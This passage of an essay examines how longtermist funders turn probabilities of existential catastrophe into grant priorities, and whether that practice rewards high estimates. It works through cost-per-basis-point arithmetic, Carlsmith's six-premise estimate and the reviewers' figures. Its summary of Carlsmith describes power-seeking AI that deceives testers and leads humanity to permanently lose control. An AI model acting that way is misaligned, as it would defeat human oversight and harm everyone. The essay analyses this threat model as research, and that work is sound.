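# How longtermist funders use probabilities of catastrophe, and whether their grants reward high estimates

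## How longtermist funders turn a probability into a priority

Longtermist funders are philanthropists and foundations that try to protect humanity's long-run future. To choose among problems as different as pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence, they rely partly on estimates of how much good an extra dollar would do on each, and favour the problems with the highest estimates. One input is the probability that the problem ends in a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Other things equal, a higher stated probability gives a problem a stronger claim on grants. Many of the people who state these probabilities work in fields that the funders pay for, so those who want grants may have a reason to state high ones.

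Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) quotes a 2013 conversation in which Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised the concern that people who believe the risks are larger are more likely to write about them. This could make published estimates too high even if nobody exaggerates.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may not have been born yet. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other event that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential, such as the rise of a world dictatorship that could never fall. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic argument for treating such events differently from other disasters. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills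 everyone. Most people think the difference between the first two is larger. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was much larger, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If he is right, most of the loss from an existential catastrophe would be in the future, and even a small chance of one matters a great deal.

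Nobody can calculate that chance from past cases. The probabilities in this field are credences, or subjective probabilities, which are usually defined by the bets a person would accept. Someone with a credence of 10% in an event would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens, and would sell the same ticket for anything above 10 cents. A bet on human extinction is imaginary because nobody would be left to collect, so people who quote bad odds on it don't lose money as they would in ordinary betting.

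### Who the funders are

Open Philanthropy is the largest longtermist funder. It began as GiveWell Labs at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and most of its grant money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Only part of its budget is available for existential risk, because it splits its giving among several moral outlooks, a policy it calls worldview diversification.

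The FTX Future Fund opened in 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and wound down the same year, when the exchange came close to collapse. Decrypt's *FTX Foundation Shutters Effective Altruism Fund as Key Execs Resign* reported that the fund's leaders left as it closed.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money, mostly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, through a procedure called the S-process. Each evaluator ranks the candidate projects. The funders then decide how much to defer to each evaluator, and funders who want to support the same project split the cost. According to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the S-process has moved more than $100 million, including money from a second programme that also used it. The procedure does not require anyone to write down a probability of catastrophe, but such an estimate can still influence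 how evaluators rank projects.

The Long-Term Future Fund, the smallest of the four, pooled donations from 2017 onwards and specialised in small grants to individuals and early-stage projects. Its managers announced its closure in 2026 with about $3.7 million left to spend. That August, its parent, EA Funds, launched a successor called the Transformative AI Fund.

These funders have not judged independently. EA Funds and Open Philanthropy shared staff for years, and when EA Funds announced that the two would separate, the chair of the Long-Term Future Fund was already an Open Philanthropy employee. Moskovitz and Tallinn both contributed to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform that now runs the S-process for several donors at once. In a group this small, an estimate that one funder finds persuasive has a fair chance of reaching the others.

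The funders' circle also prefers numbers, so a funder who asks how likely a catastrophe is expects a figure. All four funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how money and time can do the most good. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace part of the circle's style to the "rationalists", a community that grew up around the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and his Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They say the rationalists' norms include a preference for quantitative calculation in deciding what is true and what is ethically sound.

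### Three factors that multiply

The arithmetic goes back to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy. Around 2013, at GiveWell Labs, he began to compare causes by their importance, tractability and "uncrowdedness", meaning how few others were already funding them. His version was informal, and analysts could use these headings to weigh a cause in words. *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, credits the next step to Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, who gave each factor a definition with units in late 2014. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, published a version of this in 2016 under the names scale, solvability and neglectedness, and added a scoring rubric.

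| Factor | Ratio | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Scale (importance) | good done ÷ share of the problem solved | How much better would the world be without this problem? |
| Solvability (tractability) | share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources | If spending doubled, how much of the remaining problem would go away? |
| Neglectedness | proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar | How big a step is one more dollar, given what others already spend? |

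Multiply the three and the middle terms cancel:

(good done ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ increase in resources) × (increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The right-hand side is the number a funder wants. In calculus terms, *I* is the value of solving the whole problem, *R* is current spending on it, and *p(R)* is the share that this spending solves. One more dollar then does *I × dp/dR* of good, and the framework splits *dp/dR* into the product of *dp/d(ln R)*, which is solvability, and *1/R*, which is neglectedness. The split is useful when returns are roughly logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending solves about the same share of the problem, because solvability is then a single number that an analyst can guess without drawing the whole curve. In 2022, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder proposed replacing neglectedness with a measure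 they call leverage, to cover problems where returns are constant or increasing.

The formula simplifies further when both problems are existential risks. "Solving" a risk means removing it, so its scale is its probability times the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy. That value could be astronomical, and nobody can estimate it with any confidence, but it is the same whether an engineered virus or a rogue AI causes the catastrophe. It therefore cancels out, and the ratio of the two risks' scales is the ratio of their stated probabilities.

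The people who built this framework and the people who use it know each other well. When Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours interviewed Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, for *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, he introduced her employer as his organisation's largest donor. Open Philanthropy's 2014 investigation rested mainly on conversations with Shulman and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who both worked at organisations in the field under review. Outsiders would find it much harder to check the inputs than the algebra. There is no sign that either man exaggerated the risks, and Baum told Open Philanthropy that he knew of no credible estimate of the total.

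### The scoring rubric

The three factors vary by many powers of ten from one problem to the next, so 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original values, so an analyst adds each problem's three scores and compares the totals.

| Score | Scale: fall in extinction risk if the problem vanished | Neglectedness: direct yearly spending | Solvability: share solved by doubling that spending |
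|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | | |
| 14 | 1% | | |
| 12 | 0.1% | $100,000 or less | |
| 10 | 0.01% | $1 million | |
| 8 | 0.001% | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | $100 billion | 0.01% |

Other columns beside the scale column use different units, so that a funder can compare existential risks with ordinary causes. A 0.01% fall in extinction risk is on the same row as saving ten million years of healthy life every year. Curing cancer scores 12, the same as removing a 0.1% chance of extinction. These equivalences are judgement calls, and a reader who gives less weight to future people would set them quite differently. Comparisons within the extinction column don't depend on them.

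The best-known probabilities for that column come from *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years from each of a range of sources. The last column below applies the rubric to some of his figures, without adjusting for the fact that they also include non-extinction catastrophes.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate, next 100 years | Scale score |
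|---|---|---|
| All sources together | 1 in 6 | 16.4 |
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with humanity's) | 1 in 10 | 16 |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 | 12 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 | 12 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 |

Suppose the world spends $100 million a year on reducing each of two risks, AI and nuclear war (6 points each for neglectedness), and doubling that spending would remove 1% of either risk (4 points each for solvability). AI then totals 26 points and nuclear war 22. Four points represent a factor of 100, so a dollar would do 100 times as much good on AI, entirely because of the difference between Ord's two probabilities.

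80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a comparison when the gap is four points or more, and considers it a close call when the gap is three or less. If the estimate for AI fell from 10% to 3%, with everything else fixed, the gap would shrink to just under three points. A disagreement of that size is small compared with the usual spread of opinion on AI, but it is enough to move the comparison from reasonable confidence to a close call.

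A cause's score falls, however, as its field attracts more money. In 2014 Open Philanthropy found only a few small organisations working on global catastrophic risks in general, with combined budgets of a few million dollars a year; the two largest spent about $1.1 million each. Spending at that level scores about nine points for neglectedness, while $100 million a year scores six. Raising that much would therefore lower a cause's score by about three points, most of the four-point gap between AI and nuclear war in the example. A field that keeps growing would need a higher probability, or better projects, to hold its place in the ranking.

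The probabilities also differ in the evidence behind them. Natural disasters at least have a geological record. Open Philanthropy started from the five great mass extinctions of the last 540 million years, or roughly one every 100 million years, and arrived at a baseline of about one in a million per century, adding that it could readily believe a figure ten or a hundred times higher or lower. It found no reliable estimates for new technologies. The astronomer Martin Rees had given humanity a 50% chance of surviving the century, a figure that Baum said is sensitive to many poorly characterised details. To discount future benefits, the British government's Stern Review of climate economics (2006) assumed a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, which compounds to nearly 10% a century. AI's place at the top of Ord's table therefore rests on a kind of estimate that has no track record.

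Open Philanthropy has used estimates of this kind to direct its staff's attention. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that in 2016 Karnofsky, after talking to technical advisers, thought it reasonable to put a 10% probability on "transformative AI" within 20 years. The advisers were AI experts who belonged to the effective altruism community. Cotra called the estimate an important part of the case for making AI a focus area and giving it extra attention from senior staff. When the organisation planned a large expansion of its giving in 2018 and 2019, she began a long study of AI timelines, because she thought this was the most urgent empirical question that could affect the budget. Karnofsky's 10% was the probability that the technology would arrive, not that it would cause a catastrophe. It was still a factor in the same product, because AI can cause a catastrophe only if it is built.

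### The price of a basis point

Funders who compare existential risks often express the result as the price of removing one basis point (0.01 percentage points) of existential risk. This price is the extra money spent divided by the number of basis points it removes.

This example again assumes that the world spends $100 million a year on a problem and that doubling the spending would remove 1% of the risk. These are round numbers for illustration. The three levels of risk come from a prize contest that the FTX Future Fund ran in 2022.

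| Stated risk | In basis points | Removed by an extra $100 million | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 700 | 7 | $14.3 million |
| 15% | 1,500 | 15 | $6.7 million |
| 35% | 3,500 | 35 | $2.9 million |

The projects and staff are the same in all three rows. Only the stated probability changes, and when it rises fivefold, the price falls to a fifth. The table assumes that doubling the effort removes the same 1% of the risk however large the risk is, which a critic could fairly dispute.

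Whether a lower price wins a grant depends on how much the funder will pay. Open Philanthropy publishes a bar for its health and wellbeing grants, which is that each dollar should create as much value as giving about $2,000 to a person in the United States who earns $50,000 a year. The public figures for existential risk are much rougher. A forum writer who signs as Linch asked for some in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021) and offered his own. He was comfortable funding work at about $100 million per basis point (0.01 percentage points) of risk reduction, if the estimate could survive scrutiny. At $300 million he leaned towards funding the work if the grant was urgent. At $1 billion he leaned weakly against, though he would still fund research and early-stage work, and he was opposed at prices well above $10 billion.

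He reached his figures by extrapolating backwards from one project he knew of that people had moved from "no" to "yes" in recent years. He then adjusted for his likely bias in the project's favour and for money that might arrive later. In September 2022 he added a note that the figures were off-the-cuff and that he now saw more reasons to raise them than to lower them. He also worried about information cascades, in which people repeat a number because others have repeated it.

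*Thresholds 1: what does good look like for longtermism*, by the charity evaluator SoGive, collected his answer and about seven others. The median central estimate was $1 billion per basis point, and the median low and high estimates were $100 million and $5.17 billion. SoGive tentatively adopted the middle figure, about £750 million, as its standard. Some respondents worked backwards. One started from a colleague's guess that the Long-Term Future Fund does 10 to 100 times as much good per dollar as global health grants and derived $34 million to $340 million per basis point, though he called the method wrong himself. The answers came from two forum posts and their comments, where later respondents could see earlier figures, although Linch wrote that others had arrived at similar numbers independently.

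Cotra's estimate has the closest tie to a funder. Open Philanthropy expects to spend its whole endowment eventually, so each dollar it grants today should do at least as much good as the last dollar it will ever give. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she estimated that spending those last dollars would cost roughly $200 trillion per world saved. Linch's discussion thread converts this to $20 billion per basis point (a ten-thousandth of a world), which is twenty times SoGive's median and two hundred times Linch's comfortable price. Her figure is best read as the most Open Philanthropy expected to have to pay, because Cotra's team meant it to be conservative. They based it on research into faster responses to new pathogens, which looked robust and could absorb a great deal of money, and they thought at the time that work on AI was more cost-effective.

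If future people count for nothing, cutting extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) still saves 800,000 of the eight billion people now alive in expectation, which is worth £4 billion at SoGive's standard of £5,000 per life. Linch's and SoGive's bars are both well below this. A funder who applies them therefore requires existential-risk work to save present lives more cheaply than good health charities do. SoGive guesses that the respondents were discounting their estimates for uncertainty without saying so. At Cotra's $20 billion, the cost is about $25,000 per living person saved, several times what the best health charities need to save a life, so the case for paying it depends on counting future generations.

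In the illustrative table, a 7% risk gives a cost of $14.3 million per basis point, which already passes Linch's test comfortably, so raising the estimate to 35% doesn't change the result. On the same assumptions, the cost reaches $100 million per basis point only when the stated risk falls to 1%, and $1 billion when it falls to 0.1%, which is Ord's figure for nuclear war. If the bar is fixed, an advocate therefore gains most from raising an estimate that starts low.

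A reader of SoGive's post asked why a funder should have a bar when it could fund the most cost-effective work first and stop when the money runs out. Under that rule, every increase in the stated probability moves the cause up the ranking. One foundation may use both methods, with a bar for individual grants and something closer to a ranking when senior staff divide the budget among causes.

The stated probability also caps what a funder should ever pay for a cause. Linch illustrated this with Ord's table. Asteroids carry a risk of one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point, so at $100 million per basis point, removing asteroid risk completely is worth $1 million. By the same calculation, removing the risk from climate change, at ten basis points, is worth $1 billion, counting only its direct threat to humanity's survival. For AI, at 1 in 10, the ceiling is $100 billion. One commenter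 in the thread estimated the wealth behind the whole movement at perhaps $50 billion, so the ceiling places no practical limit on AI spending, whereas the estimate for asteroids could lead a funder to rule out the cause before reading any proposals.

People who believe the risk is high also tend to think that reducing it costs little. One commenter on SoGive's post, who thought the entire future might depend on the next few years of AI, suggested that work to slow AI down could cost as little as $1 million per basis point of risk reduced, a thousandth of SoGive's median. He may have been right about his examples, but SoGive thought that charities' estimates of their own cost-effectiveness were likely to be biased and that most longtermist projects published none, which leaves an outside evaluator with no clearly reliable way to check.

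### Known faults of the framework

An analyst who uses the informal version, asking first whether a problem is neglected and then whether it is tractable, can easily give credit twice for the fact that few people have yet tried the easy things. The formal definitions remove this overlap in principle, but the analyst still has to guess what a doubling of spending would achieve without counting the field's small size again. Indirect work can also be counted twice. Governments and companies do a good deal that affects a risk without being aimed at it, and the analyst must count that work once, either as existing spending or as a reason why more dedicated spending would change little.

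Results also depend on how an analyst defines a problem. Malaria looks more pressing than "global health" because it is one of the better parts of global health. The framework breaks down when the definition is too narrow. If helping one poor person whom no charity has reached counts as a separate problem, its neglectedness is infinite, though helping her does no more good per dollar than helping her neighbour. Analysts of existential risks can be tempted to use two definitions at once. "AI risk" can cover every way that advanced machines might ruin the future, which makes the probability large, while the spending figure covers only one small research specialism, which makes the field look neglected. Both figures have to use the same definition, and a funder should check this before arguing about the probability.

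Some critics inside effective altruism go further and say that the three factors are unnecessary. They argue that anyone who can estimate all three can estimate good done per dollar directly, and should do so using the best available evidence on particular projects. Defenders of the factors reply that some quantities are easier to judge separately. Most people could not say what another $1,000 would do for AI safety, but they may have a view on how bad a failure would be and how much money the field already has.

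Solvability, the remaining factor, is usually the hardest of the three to estimate because it depends on what future work will achieve. In 2014 Open Philanthropy wrote that it had no strong understanding of how extra funding would reduce global catastrophic risk. Errors in solvability can outweigh errors in the probability. A stated risk of 10% can rise at most tenfold, to 100%, which adds two points on the rubric, while the solvability column spans eight. In the basis-point example, suppose that doubling the money removes 0.1% of the risk instead of 1%. Reducing the risk by a basis point then costs $28.6 million even for someone who puts the risk at 35%, twice what it cost under the original assumption for someone who put it at 7%.

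## The case for giving by explicit probabilities

A funder that pays to reduce a risk has to judge, at least roughly, how large the risk is, even if it keeps that judgement private. Suppose a foundation will pay up to $100 million for each basis point (0.01 percentage points) of risk removed, and a charity asks it for $10 million for work that should remove 1% of some risk. The work is worth the money only if it removes at least a tenth of a basis point, so the risk must be at least 0.1%. The foundation is therefore acting as though the risk is at least that high if it pays, and lower if it declines. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy, makes the same point about the future in general: people's actions often amount to bets on it, even when they have made no forecast.

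The single grant shows only that the foundation thinks the risk is high enough to justify paying, which could mean 0.2% or 20%. A funder that divides one budget between AI and pandemics has to compare the sizes of two risks. Defenders of explicit probabilities say that the funder should then write its estimates down, so that other people can challenge them, compare them with their own and press for a revision. Carlsmith gave numbers partly because he thought they conveyed his views better than a phrase like "significant risk" and made disagreement more productive. Two people who both call a risk "significant" may not realize that one means 1% and the other means 40%.

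### Why the Future Fund published its numbers

Nick Beckstead, who led the FTX Future Fund, applied this argument to his own organisation in September 2022. He published three of his probability estimates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any human job at human cost or less, and offered prizes to anyone who could change them substantially.

| Proposition | Beckstead's credence |
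|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humans lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of their future potential | 15% |

Beckstead wrote that the fund's decision to make AI one of its top priorities depended on several very difficult judgement calls that outsiders had not examined closely enough. He thought it quite possible that the whole concern with AI was a misguided sideshow, that the fund should care about AI even more, or that it was working on the wrong parts of the problem. He strongly suspected that at least one of these was true, and finding out which could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

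Beckstead called his figures fair betting odds and said they did not come from detailed models with strong empirical support. They were his own credences, and he did not claim that the rest of the team or the fund's donors shared them.

He based his dates for AGI partly on the belief that computers would eventually do whatever brains can do. He expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving over the coming decades but was less sure about later ones, so he gave more probability to the earlier years. Recent progress impressed him enough that he would not rule out AGI within five or ten years, though no argument for such an early date persuaded him much. His yearly probability falls in a roughly straight line to about half its starting value in 2100, with a long tail after that. The published figures fit this description. A yearly probability that starts at just over 1% and falls steadily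 to about 0.5% adds up to about 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100.

For the third credence he relied mainly on Carlsmith, whose probabilities he found pretty reasonable, although he thought their product was perhaps somewhat low.

After FTX's collapse left the Future Fund's competition without money, Schukraft (2022) wrote in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that Open Philanthropy, which shared the competition's aim, wanted to keep testing its arguments about AI and would run its own contest.

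### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report was part of an Open Philanthropy project called Worldview Investigations. He introduced it in a forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where he said that the report gave his personal views, which were rough and unstable, and not Open Philanthropy's.

He examined one route to catastrophe, in which people build AI systems that seek power over humans because the systems' objectives are flawed, and then lose control of them. His argument is about what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or persuasion (advanced capability). They also make and carry out plans to pursue objectives (agentic planning), using models of the world that accurately represent what gaining and keeping power would achieve (strategic awareness).

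Each premise below describes something that happens by 2070. Carlsmith gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied. The last column shows the product up to that row.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
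| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

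The first figure comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which drew on other Open Philanthropy research and which he did not defend in the report. He based the second on his expectation that planning and strategic awareness would be useful in many jobs, and left 20% for the possibility that collections of narrower systems would do those jobs instead.

Premises 3 and 5 lower the overall probability most. On premise 3, Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that never sought power in any circumstances, but a developer needs only a system that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets. Developers can limit those circumstances and train against any power-seeking they observe, and the threat of lawsuits or a public backlash could deter them from releasing a doubtful system. A system might deceive its testers, but only if it has the right incentives and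 nobody catches it. He found it hard to say how these considerations would balance out, and settled on 40%.

He gave premise 4 a higher figure because, if safe systems are much harder to build, some developers will probably release unsafe ones. He expected weaker systems to misbehave first and give some warning, but he was pessimistic about cooperation among many developers with different levels of caution. On premise 5, he noted that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that damage on this scale falls far short of the loss of all human power. He admitted that he had not thought much about premise 6.

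To test the result, Carlsmith put low and high values into the premises, and the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about. He also restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He did not think this did much to remove the possible biases, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

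One such bias comes from multiplying the probabilities. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, and they may hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, so each added step tends to bias the product downward. The product also leaves out catastrophes that happen without all six premises being true, for which Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two. He worried more generally about his own judgement, because his friends and colleagues, the people he talked to most about AI risk, were far more concerned about it than most people. He tried to allow for this but doubted that he could do it well.

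In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note has no new figures for the premises, so a reader cannot tell from it which premise he had changed his mind about.

The revision changes how Carlsmith's estimate compares with Beckstead's 15%. Dividing Carlsmith's total by the 65% for premise 1 gives the risk if APS systems become feasible. That risk is about 8% on the six original figures, and more than 15% on the later, unexplained total if premise 1 stayed the same. The first result is close to the 7% that Beckstead said would significantly alter the fund's thinking, and the second is roughly in line with Beckstead's own estimate. The comparison is inexact because Beckstead's estimate also covers catastrophes after 2070 and uses a different definition of the technology.

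### The research on dates and growth

On when AGI would arrive, Beckstead cited two other Open Philanthropy researchers, one of them Ajeya Cotra. In a 2020 report, Cotra estimated how much computation developers would need to train a transformative AI system, and when they could afford it. She used biological quantities as reference points, including a low one based on the human brain and a very high one based on the whole of evolution. Beckstead held a similar view. He spread his belief evenly on a logarithmic scale from the brain's computation to a few powers of ten below evolution's, so each tenfold increase in that range was equally likely to be the one that sufficed. Cotra later revised her forecast towards earlier dates.

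Tom Davidson's report on timelines, from 2021, used much less information. He wanted to know what someone should believe who ignored the details of current AI and knew little more than how long people had been trying to build AGI without success. In the simplest version of this method, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If *f* is the chance an observer would have given to the very first year, and *n* years have since passed without success, the chance of success within the next *m* years is:

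*m* ÷ (1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Suppose *n* is 65 years and *m* is 16. If the observer's estimate of the first-year chance, *f*, is 1 in 300, the answer is 4.2%. An estimate of 1 in 100 gives 8.9%, and 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%. The result depends mostly on *f*, for which there is no direct evidence. Davidson used a more elaborate version, and his central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Beckstead used that result as a starting point, before any more detailed model.

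In a second report, Davidson considered whether the world economy could be growing 30% a year by 2100, roughly ten times its recent rate. The Future Fund thought AI could transform the century partly because it expected advanced AI to push growth well above 10% a year.

### What the reviewers said

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of Carlsmith's report and published twelve of them, some with his replies. An economist who works on AI also wrote one but declined to publish it in that form. The reviewers included academic philosophers, AI researchers and people who work in AI safety. The table lists their figures for three of the premises and their overall probability of catastrophe by 2070.

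| Reviewer | Premise 1 | Premise 3 | Premise 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous academic computer scientist | over 99% | none given | far below 1% | under 0.001% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 80% | 90% | 2% |
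| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | 95% | merged with others | over 77% |

Seven of the twelve estimates were lower than Carlsmith's, and the median was just under 3%. The highest was almost four million times the lowest. On 80,000 Hours' scoring rubric, that is a difference of about 13 points, more than the 10-point difference between AI and asteroids in Ord's table.

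The premises show where people disagree. Thorstad, a philosopher, was more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would become feasible, and he agreed that a permanent loss of human power would very probably be a catastrophe. Their estimates differ mostly because of premises 3 and 5. Thorstad wanted a more positive argument that AI systems would tend to seek power at all, and he doubted that humanity's loss of power would be permanent. The software engineer and Wallace both arrived at 2%, but for different reasons, so a funder would need different evidence to change each one's mind. Wallace thought that APS systems probably would not arrive by 2070. The engineer thought they probably would, but gave premise 4 only 10% because people could be expected to respond to early failures.

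In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted that the risk was at least 5% but called that number much too low. He expected institutions to respond so badly that they could fail even if the technical problem was fairly easy. He and Kokotajlo both suspected that a long chain of premises had pushed Carlsmith's estimate down. Lifland similarly objected that Carlsmith asked what would have to go wrong rather than what would have to go right. By October 2023, Open Philanthropy had also paid for reviews by 21 superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts.

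These reviews are good evidence that explicit numbers help people find where they disagree, but much weaker evidence that the numbers help them resolve the disagreement.

### Did criticism change the estimates?

A commenter under Beckstead's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the funders had already received strong criticism and carried on as before. The commenter pointed to Holden Karnofsky, who had written that after the reviews he believed more strongly in the "most important century" hypothesis, the idea that AI could make this century the most important in history. The commenter argued that anyone who agreed with the critical reviews of Davidson's reports would not use those reports in decisions as Karnofsky and Beckstead did, and quoted from six of the reviews in support.

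Three of them concern the timelines report. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser said that the precision of a final figure of 7.3% hid vague inputs and arbitrary choices, and that a wider range was appropriate. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern was not comfortable using a single probability measure for this kind of uncertainty. The economist Robin Hanson thought the framework left out too much and was better suited to estimating a median date than the small chance of an early one, which was the report's main output.

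The other three are economists' reviews of the growth report. Ben Jones thought 30% growth was very unlikely but said he might be wrong. Dietrich Vollrath thought the probability was very low, "Like 0% low", because demand and limits on output would hold growth back. Paul Gaggl accepted that such growth was possible but questioned how long it could last. Two other reviewers, one of them Aschenbrenner, a researcher at the Future Fund, found little to dispute in the report.

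Davidson replied that the passages from Hájek, Strasser and Halpern were about precision, not about whether his estimate was too high or too low. He also thought the reviews were more favorable than the extracts suggested. Halpern, for instance, had called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive. Davidson agreed that Jones and Vollrath gave explosive growth a much lower probability than he did, and said he had explained in his published responses why he still disagreed. He thought the exchange showed that some experts disagreed for known reasons, and made it less likely that his side had missed a major consideration.

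The published passages on the timelines report mostly support Davidson. Halpern wrote that if the goal was a single estimate, this one was probably as reasonable as any other, and none of the three gave a lower number. Hanson's criticism is harder to treat as a complaint about precision, and Davidson's reply did not address it. A method that puts the highest yearly chance at the start will overstate the chance of early success if the true probability is concentrated later, so Hanson's criticism could mean that 8% was too high.

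The critic has the better case on growth, because two of the three academic economists thought Davidson's probability was far too high. Beckstead still cited the growth report to support his expectations about AI.

Precision also matters when money depends on the answer. If Hájek and Strasser are right that only a range is defensible, a funder that ranks causes by the middle of the range claims to know more than it does. Even if Davidson is right about what the reviewers wrote, the critic could be right that their reviews should have changed how the funders used the figures.

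The reviews of Carlsmith raise a similar doubt. He more than doubled his estimate in May 2022, although the median estimate in the ten original reviews is 2%, well below his original 5%. He may have had good reasons, such as faster progress in AI, and a reviewer's low estimate is a poor reason to change one's mind if the argument behind it fails. Beckstead called the reviews helpful to varying degrees but did not explain why they had not changed his view more. The commenter on the forum asked for a similar explanation about the reviews of Davidson's reports, because potential critics of the fund could not tell what kind of argument would persuade it.

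Publishing the estimates has made them easier to correct. Anyone can read Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3, see why Thorstad put it at 0.1%, and work out how Thorstad's figure would change the overall estimate. But there is no clear case here of a critical review that lowered a funder's estimate, and the one documented revision was upward.

### What Coefficient Giving says now

The sums that depend on these judgements have grown. By early 2025, Open Philanthropy had made more than 310 grants on AI risk, worth over $450 million, according to its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its grants for technical AI safety alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving renamed its AI programme Navigating Transformative AI in October 2025, but its *AI Program Update* (2025) states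 that the vast majority of the work the programme funds still aims to reduce catastrophic risk.

Its leaders now describe that risk mostly in words. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in the letter that people who expected AGI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had, and that rapid progress now looked to him like the default. He gave no probability of catastrophe. He wrote that technical grants had risen because more capable AI had made experimental safety research more tractable, and because the field now lacked money and talent more than ideas. In the three-factor framework, this is a claim about solvability. Berger also described diversifying, favouring work likely to help in many different futures, which a funder can do without settling on one probability.

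In a September 2026 interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger recalled the original reasoning about AI as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". George Rosenfeld, the deputy director for global catastrophic risks, came a little closer to a figure in *A personal letter on transformative AI*, written to his family and friends in April 2026. He wrote that humanity would more likely than not avoid the worst outcomes, but that the risks were still probably greater than those from any other problem. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals on AI governance describes the extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity by misaligned AI as "plausible".

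These statements fit a probability of 2% as well as one of 40%. On the rubric, that difference is worth 2.6 points, enough to turn a reasonably confident comparison between two causes into a close one. A critic who thinks Coefficient Giving's estimate is too high has no current figure to dispute, and Carlsmith's dates from 2022. Coefficient Giving may well use more exact estimates internally, but outsiders can't correct those.

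Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson all left in 2025. Berger wrote that Coefficient Giving increasingly needs researchers who can turn outside work on AI into plans for grants, and that rebuilding an AI research team may be a priority for 2026.

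## The case that this way of giving rewards high estimates

Critics say this way of giving pushes the stated probabilities up, and they have described at least four ways this could happen. Applicants may overstate the risk. People who think the risk is high may be more likely to join the field and stay in it. Funders then pay those people to argue their case and pay almost nobody to argue against it. And people in fields that compete for the same money may present their own problem as a threat to humanity's survival. Only overstatement requires dishonesty, so the other three could raise estimates even if everyone in the field were sincere.

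### Applicants who overstate the risk
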